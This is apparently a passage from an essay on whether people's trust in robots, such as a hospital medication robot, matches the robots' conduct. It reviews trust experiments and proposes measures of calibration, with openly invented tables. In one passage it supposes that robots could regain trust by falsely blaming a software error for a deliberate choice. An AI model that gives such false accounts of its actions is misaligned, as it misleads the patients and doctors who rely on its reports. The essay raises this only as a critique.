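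Lena's decision also affected trust less than people's general attitude to robots did, which had an effect of 0.044. This is surprising because half of the people were judging a human nurse, though she also took instructions from an AI system.

Soares and colleagues summarise six earlier studies by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in which a nurse or robot had orders to medicate a patient by force. People were equally willing to accept a nurse or a robot that disobeyed the orders and respected the patient's refusal. They were less willing to accept forced medication from a robot than from a human. They trusted humans more than robots, but whether the nurse or robot obeyed the orders made no difference to trust.

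All these people were judging a story about a patient's care, and only 11.5% of those in the study by Soares and colleagues had ever needed such care themselves. A patient who has just heard "you will have to take the medication" might rate Lena's trustworthiness quite differently.

Still, the findings are a reason to be careful about using trust scores to improve a robot. The Andersons' robot accepts a refusal when the medicine would only make the patient more comfortable. If the hospital adjusted the robot to raise its trustworthiness score, as measured in these studies, the robot might start insisting that such patients take the medicine, which would violate its own principle for a gain of a quarter of a point.

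### Following a robot that has just failed

In the best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots, published in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people, one at a time, to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. A few minutes later a fire alarm went off, and each person left the room to find artificial smoke in the corridor and the robot offering to lead the way out. All 26 people followed it, including those it had guided badly. In small follow-up experiments, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the way they had come in.

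Following the robot may have been reasonable. People may have assumed that whoever put an emergency robot in the building had programmed its escape route more carefully than its route to the meeting room. Some may also have suspected that a university would not really put them in danger. But neither reason would justify following the robot into a dark room.

People do sometimes learn from a robot's mistakes. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) cites another study by Robinette and colleagues in which a guide robot's poor performance lowered people's trust, and people who trusted it less were less likely to use it. Pressure may help explain why people sometimes keep trusting a robot that performs badly. Everett and colleagues note that people are more likely to trust AI when a demanding task takes up more of their attention. A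 nurse handling two emergencies may accept a recommendation from the medication robot that she would have questioned on a quiet morning.

Everett and colleagues also cite cases of excessive trust in financial decisions, in identifying food, and in telling enemy fighters from civilians. In simulated flights, people who received recommendations from an AI system made more errors, both in what they did and in what they failed to do, than people who did not. In a simulated drone strike, people who had help from AI felt less responsible for their decisions. If the robot's emails made a nurse feel less responsible, she might stop looking for missed doses that the robot failed to report.

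These are mainly failures of performance trust. Moral advice raises a further problem, because people say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones but change their judgements about as much in response to either. People can accept a good argument from a source they distrust, so this may not mean that they trust the machine more than they admit. That explanation is less reassuring given another finding that Everett and colleagues cite, that AI moral advice persuades people even when it comes without good reasons. They suggest that people may be settling for advice that seems good enough.

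A hospital's surveys could mislead it, because families might report little trust in the robot's views on whether to override a refusal while their decisions increasingly match its recommendations.

### Skill, warmth and stated principles

When people have little other information about a robot, its skill at a task can make it seem honest. In the first of two experiments by Christoforakos and colleagues, 155 people watched a one-minute video of a robot playing a shell game, in which it guessed which of three shells hid an object. In one version it was right three times out of four, and in the other once out of four.

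People expected to trust the better guesser more (3.03 against 2.10 out of 7, partial eta squared 0.145). They also rated it higher on a scale combining the words "trustworthy", "good", "truthful", "unbiased" and "honest" (3.23 against 2.70 out of 5, partial eta squared 0.102). But neither robot had done anything honest or dishonest. The video was also weak evidence of skill, because a robot guessing at random would get at least three right about 11% of the time.

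Similarly, if a robot on a ward always brings the pills on time, patients may conclude that it also keeps their secrets, although punctuality is hardly any evidence of that.

Christoforakos and colleagues also varied how human the robot seemed. One version had a name, spoke and pointed to a shell, while the other showed its answers on a screen. People's trust did not differ significantly between the two. But they rated the more humanlike robot as more competent (3.79 against 3.35 out of 7), even though it had guessed no better.

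In the second experiment, 157 people watched the robot advise someone else who was guessing. The warm robot sympathised when he lost, gave him correct advice and cheered when he won. The cold one belittled him, misled him and gloated. People trusted the warm robot more, which is unsurprising, since the cold one had given bad advice. Researchers would need to add a warm robot that misleads people and a cold one that tells the truth to find out whether warmth produces unwarranted trust.

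A robot's description of its own principles had much less effect in the experiments in Banks and Koban's *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021). They showed 410 Americans a video of a robot called Ray, which stated one of five rules for how it acted: it did whatever helped itself, helped others, was logical, was good, or was normal. Ray then told seven stories in which it had both kept and broken a moral norm. In one, it cheated at a trivia game because its opponent was cheating.

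The rule made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.53, partial eta squared = 0.008). About 59% of people said they trusted Ray. Banks and Koban repeated the experiment with the robot in the same room as 76 students and again found no significant difference. But the pandemic had cut this study short, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Ray lost no trust when it said that it does whatever helps itself. One possible explanation is that it told the same stories whatever its rule, so people who judged it only by its conduct should have trusted it equally. Another is that many people took little notice of the rule. Immediately after the video, a third of them could not pick it out of a list or interpreted it differently, and by the end of the session with the students, nearly half could not.

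One result hinted that a stated principle can count against a robot. When Ray described harming someone to protect its friends, people judged this most harshly if it had said that it helps others (3.30 out of 7, against 4.30 if it had said that it is logical). They may have expected it to act as it had said it would. However, this was one of many comparisons, and follow-up tests found no reliable difference between any two rules. A hospital should not assume that patients have taken in the robot's rule about secrets because the robot recited it on their first day.

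### What a robot says after it lets someone down

Explanations could help people tell a robot's good decisions from its bad ones, or simply make people trust it more. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of explanation in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. In a simulated military mission, a human or robot partner led participants and was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

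People's belief in the partner's ability recovered whether it said it had made an error or a choice, but their belief in its benevolence and integrity recovered only when it said it had made an error. The results did not differ between human and robot partners.

This pattern makes some sense, because a partner that puts the mission before someone's safety will probably do so again. But a partner that misses a threat is also likely to miss another unless somebody repairs the sensor, and explaining the error doesn't repair it. The finding also gives designers an incentive to have robots give false explanations. If the medication robot emails a doctor because it ranked a patient's health above his privacy, it would regain more trust by blaming a software error than by telling the truth.

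Denying a moral breach can make matters worse. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo (2019) studied how 82 people responded after a robot broke a promise. The robot presented this as a failure of either competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied it. People were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot presented the broken promise as a failure of integrity and then denied it.

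Nagy and colleagues compared a robot's apologies, denials, explanations, offers of compensation and silence after it let people down. Compensation did the most to restore trust and make people willing to work with the robot again. But the robot kept letting them down, so the extra trust was justified only if the compensation was worth something to them. The first analysis of the data also found that people rated the robot as less honest after an apology than after silence. They seem to have noticed that it kept doing what it apologised for, which is a good sign for how well people's trust matches a robot's behaviour.

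Everett and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether people trust AI more when they can understand how it works. Even a clear rise in trust wouldn't show that explanations were helping. Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations to a nurse, and 80 of them are right.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
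| With explanations | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

With explanations, the nurse trusts the robot more and accepts 12 more good recommendations, but she also accepts six more bad ones. The gap between her acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10, so she has become worse at telling them apart. Whether the explanations are worthwhile depends on how much harm the six additional bad recommendations do.

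Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that when people worked with AI on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The explanations didn't improve the joint results. Confidence scores, which Dorsch and Deroy recommend, did better in the experiments Dorsch and Deroy cite, perhaps because people know to be careful when the score is low, while a fluent explanation can make any decision sound sensible.

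The medication robot's explanations would probably be most useful if it named the setting that led to its decision, so that a patient or nurse could notice if the setting was wrong. "I emailed the doctor because I care about your health" would not help them do this, because the robot could say it about every email it sends.

### How to measure calibration

To measure whether patients' trust is calibrated, a hospital could compare moral trust scores with the violation rates that auditors observe. The two are in different units, so no formula converts a violation rate of 1% into the right trust score. But the hospital can check whether patients trust the better-behaved robots more. It can also ask patients to estimate each robot's violation rate, then compare their estimates directly with the observed rates. The table gives invented results for four robots.

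| Robot | Observed violations per 1,000 decisions | Patients' average estimate | Moral trust, from 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a harsh voice | 1 | 20 | 4.1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| C, with a charming voice | 20 | 5 | 5.2 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 3.0 |

Patients trust robot B the most and D the least. They trust A too little, since it behaves best but ranks third in trust, and they trust C too much. The rank correlation between trust and good conduct is 0.4, where 1 would mean that patients had ranked all four robots in order of conduct.

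Across the four robots, patients estimate an average of about 30 violations per 1,000 decisions, close to the true average of about 27. But they overestimate robot A's rate by a factor of 20 and underestimate robot C's by a factor of four, which a hospital that looked only at averages would miss.

Four robots are too few to support a firm conclusion, and auditors would have to examine many thousands of A's decisions to be confident that its rate was so low. Some violations are also more serious than others. If B's five violations were all betrayals of secrets and C's 20 were all unnecessary reminders, patients might be right to trust C more. The hospital should count serious violations separately, or weight each violation by how much patients say they would mind it.

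It also needs to ask patients separately whether they expect the robot to follow its principle and whether they think the principle is a good one, because a single trust score combines the two. A patient who dislikes utilitarian robots might answer yes to the first question and no to the second. His low trust would not be evidence that he had misjudged how the robot behaves.

None of the experiments described here compared moral trust with a range of violation rates in this way. The coin game came closest because it recorded how honesty ratings changed as violations accumulated, but every robot behaved well for three rounds and then badly for four. Researchers could extend it by randomly assigning people to robots that keep their coins in 0%, 5%, 20% or 50% of rounds, and giving half the robots in each group a warmer voice. If trust fell as the rate rose and the voice made no difference,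 people would be responding to the robot's conduct. If the voice raised trust as much as a drop from 20% to 5% did, people would trust a warm-voiced robot that kept its coins in 20% of rounds about as much as a robot without that voice that kept them in 5%.

Matching trust to a robot's behavior would still be easier in such a game than on a ward, because the players see every violation. If the medication robot tells a daughter about her father's missed pills, he may never find out, and then he has no reason to trust the robot less. For breaches like this, patients' trust can match the robot's conduct only if someone audits the robot and tells them the results.
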